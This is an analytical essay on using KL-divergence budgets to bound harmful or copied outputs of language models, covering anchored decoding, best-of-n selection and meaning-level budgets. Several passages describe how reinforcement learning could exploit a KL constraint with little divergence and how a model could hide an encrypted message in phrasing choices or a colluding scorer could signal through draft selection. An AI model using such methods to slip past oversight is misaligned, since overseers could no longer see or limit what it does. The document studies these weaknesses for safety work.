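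When the rate was high enough for the method to follow the risky model freely, it diverged from the safe model by 0.857 nats a token on everyday prompts. At that pace, ordinary text would pass 13.8 nats, the threshold for a one-in-a-million harm, in 17 tokens. Some of this divergence must come from better content, since the risky model has more knowledge, but each departure from the safe model's wording counts against the budget whether or not it improves the answer.

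Vijayavallabh shows that keeping the budget per token while stopping the total from growing with the length of the answer leaves the policy little room to change. If the total is at most *K*, the expected number of positions where the per-token KL exceeds ε is at most *K*/ε. With a total of 13.8 nats, the policy can make an average of at most 37 changes as large as shifting an even choice to 90–10, however long the answer is.

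Choosing among whole drafts keeps the bound from growing with output length. A rule that picks one of *n* outputs from the safe model, as best-of-*n* does, can't make any output more than *n* times as probable. With 64 drafts, the largest log-ratio is at most log 64, or 4.16 nats, so a one-in-a-million harm stays below 64 in a million at any length. If only the average log-ratio (the KL divergence) were limited to 4.16 nats, the rate could reach about 35 percent.

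In Vijayavallabh's main comparison, language-model judges preferred the best of 64 drafts to a single draft from the safe model, while Anchored Decoding at 0.5 nats per token brought no clear improvement. But choosing among drafts can't add knowledge that the safe model lacks, and generating the 64 drafts took about 22 times as much computing on a server that ran only the safe model. With a larger budget, which provided no guarantee, Anchored Decoding gave better answers in some settings.

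All these guarantees apply to single outputs and depend on the safe model. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. Vijayavallabh cites it for the point that guarantees for individual queries don't always combine into one for a series of queries. The safe model may also copy because of the prompt. Even a model that never trained on a poem will repeat it if a user pastes it in and asks for it back. Vyas and colleagues consider this acceptable for copyright, but a dangerous request can similarly raise the base model's rate of harm, which raises the cap.

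### A small total can hide a large change

Suppose training raises the rate of harmful outputs from one in a million to one in a hundred and changes nothing else. The rate is now 10,000 times higher, but the KL is only 0.08 nats, less than a quarter of what one altered choice between "big" and "large" adds. At a beta of 0.05, the KL penalty would be 0.004 units of reward. A developer who compared this model with the one that had altered 40 phrasings would find the harmful model far closer to the base model in KL.

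In a comment on the forum post, a reader makes the same objection about an act that a safe model would commit once in a trillion tries. A policy that always commits it diverges from the safe model by log(1 trillion), or 27.6 nats. A 900-token answer at 0.05 nats per token diverges by 45 nats through phrasing alone.

The comment suggests a different rule, which lets the untrusted model choose only among the safe model's most likely actions, up to a combined probability of 98 percent. This would cause trouble for complete text outputs because the same answer can be worded in many ways. A harmless answer might have thousands of wordings with a probability of 0.01 percent each, while a harmful answer has a single wording with a probability of 1 percent. The harmful output would then be the most likely one, so the rule would allow it. Developers would have to group the outputs by meaning before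 applying the rule.

The post gives an example in which very little information has large consequences. A doctor asks which of two drugs to give a patient, and the answer takes only one bit. If the base model recommends each drug half the time, a policy that always recommends the wrong one diverges from the base model by 0.69 nats.

The base model's rate of harm may also be higher than developers expect in unfamiliar situations. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* studies a base model that predicts what a trusted agent would do. When uncertain, this model gives some probability to actions the trusted agent would never take, and reinforcement learning can exploit this with little KL divergence from the base model. The paper uses algorithmic information theory to argue that a KL constraint is therefore an unreliable way to control an advanced agent. It reports that current systems are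 too weak to show the predicted failure exactly, but that fine-tuning a language model gave evidence that the theory is plausibly relevant.

### Budgets for meaning and for outcomes

A budget on meaning-level KL would let a model rephrase freely while still limiting the probability of a harmful output, provided the meaning classes separate that output from harmless ones. To calculate the limit, a developer must know *q*, the base model's rate of that output. Vijayavallabh uses the rule that if none of *N* samples contains an event, its rate is below 3/*N* with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the base model's rate is at most one in a million therefore takes 3 million samples for that prompt, none of them harmful. The developer must also know the meaning-level KL, which is hard to estimate from samples when rare answers matter.

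If a developer can recognise the harm, it is easier to test the tuned model directly. By the same rule, 500 harmless outputs put the rate below 0.6 percent, which is about the cap given by a meaning-level KL of 0.044 nats. The bound is more useful when the generation method enforces the budget, as selection among drafts does. It can then cover harms that nobody thought to test for, if the base model rarely produces them.

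For copyright, grouping outputs by meaning would discard the wording, which is what the budget is supposed to protect. Copyright covers a particular expression, not the ideas behind it, as Vyas and colleagues stress. If a chapter and its paraphrase belong to the same class, a model could switch from one to the other at a meaning-level KL of zero, so verbatim copies would need their own class.

Vyas and colleagues mention distances based on semantic similarity. One is a combined measure that ignores changes up to a set distance and limits the largest log-ratio of what remains. Such a measure would have the same problem with copyright if it treated a protected passage and its paraphrase as close.

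Wording can also carry information that a reader wouldn't notice. A model that chooses 40 times between two equally likely phrasings could encode a 40-bit message. Always sending the same message would add 27.7 nats to the sequence-level KL but nothing to the meaning-level KL. A sequence-level budget of 13.8 nats would allow about 20 fixed choices, while a meaning-level budget would allow all 40. Even the sequence-level budget fails if the message is encrypted, because the choices then look random and the outputs can have the same distribution as the base model's. Vijayavallabh raises a related risk for selection, where a scorer that colludes with the user could hide information in its choice of drafts.

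Some forum participants argue that developers should limit the change in outcomes instead of the change in actions. The same inequality applies if outputs are grouped by their result. For an agent, two commands that delete the same file would count as one outcome, and rephrasing a reply would use none of the divergence budget if the user did the same thing either way. But a slightly more confident wording would use some of the budget if it persuaded a patient to take the wrong drug.

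*to limit impact limit kl divergence* models the future as depending on the model's output, which depends on the past. If the rest of the world responds to a given output in the same way whichever model wrote it, the KL between the resulting futures can't exceed the KL between the outputs. Limiting the divergence of outputs therefore also limits the divergence of outcomes, but if most of the divergence is phrasing, phrasing uses up most of the budget. Limiting outcomes directly would avoid this, but someone would have to predict what people and other programs will do with each output. Even then, a policy that caused a disaster in one case out of a hundred, where the base model caused one in a million, would diverge by only 0.08 nats.
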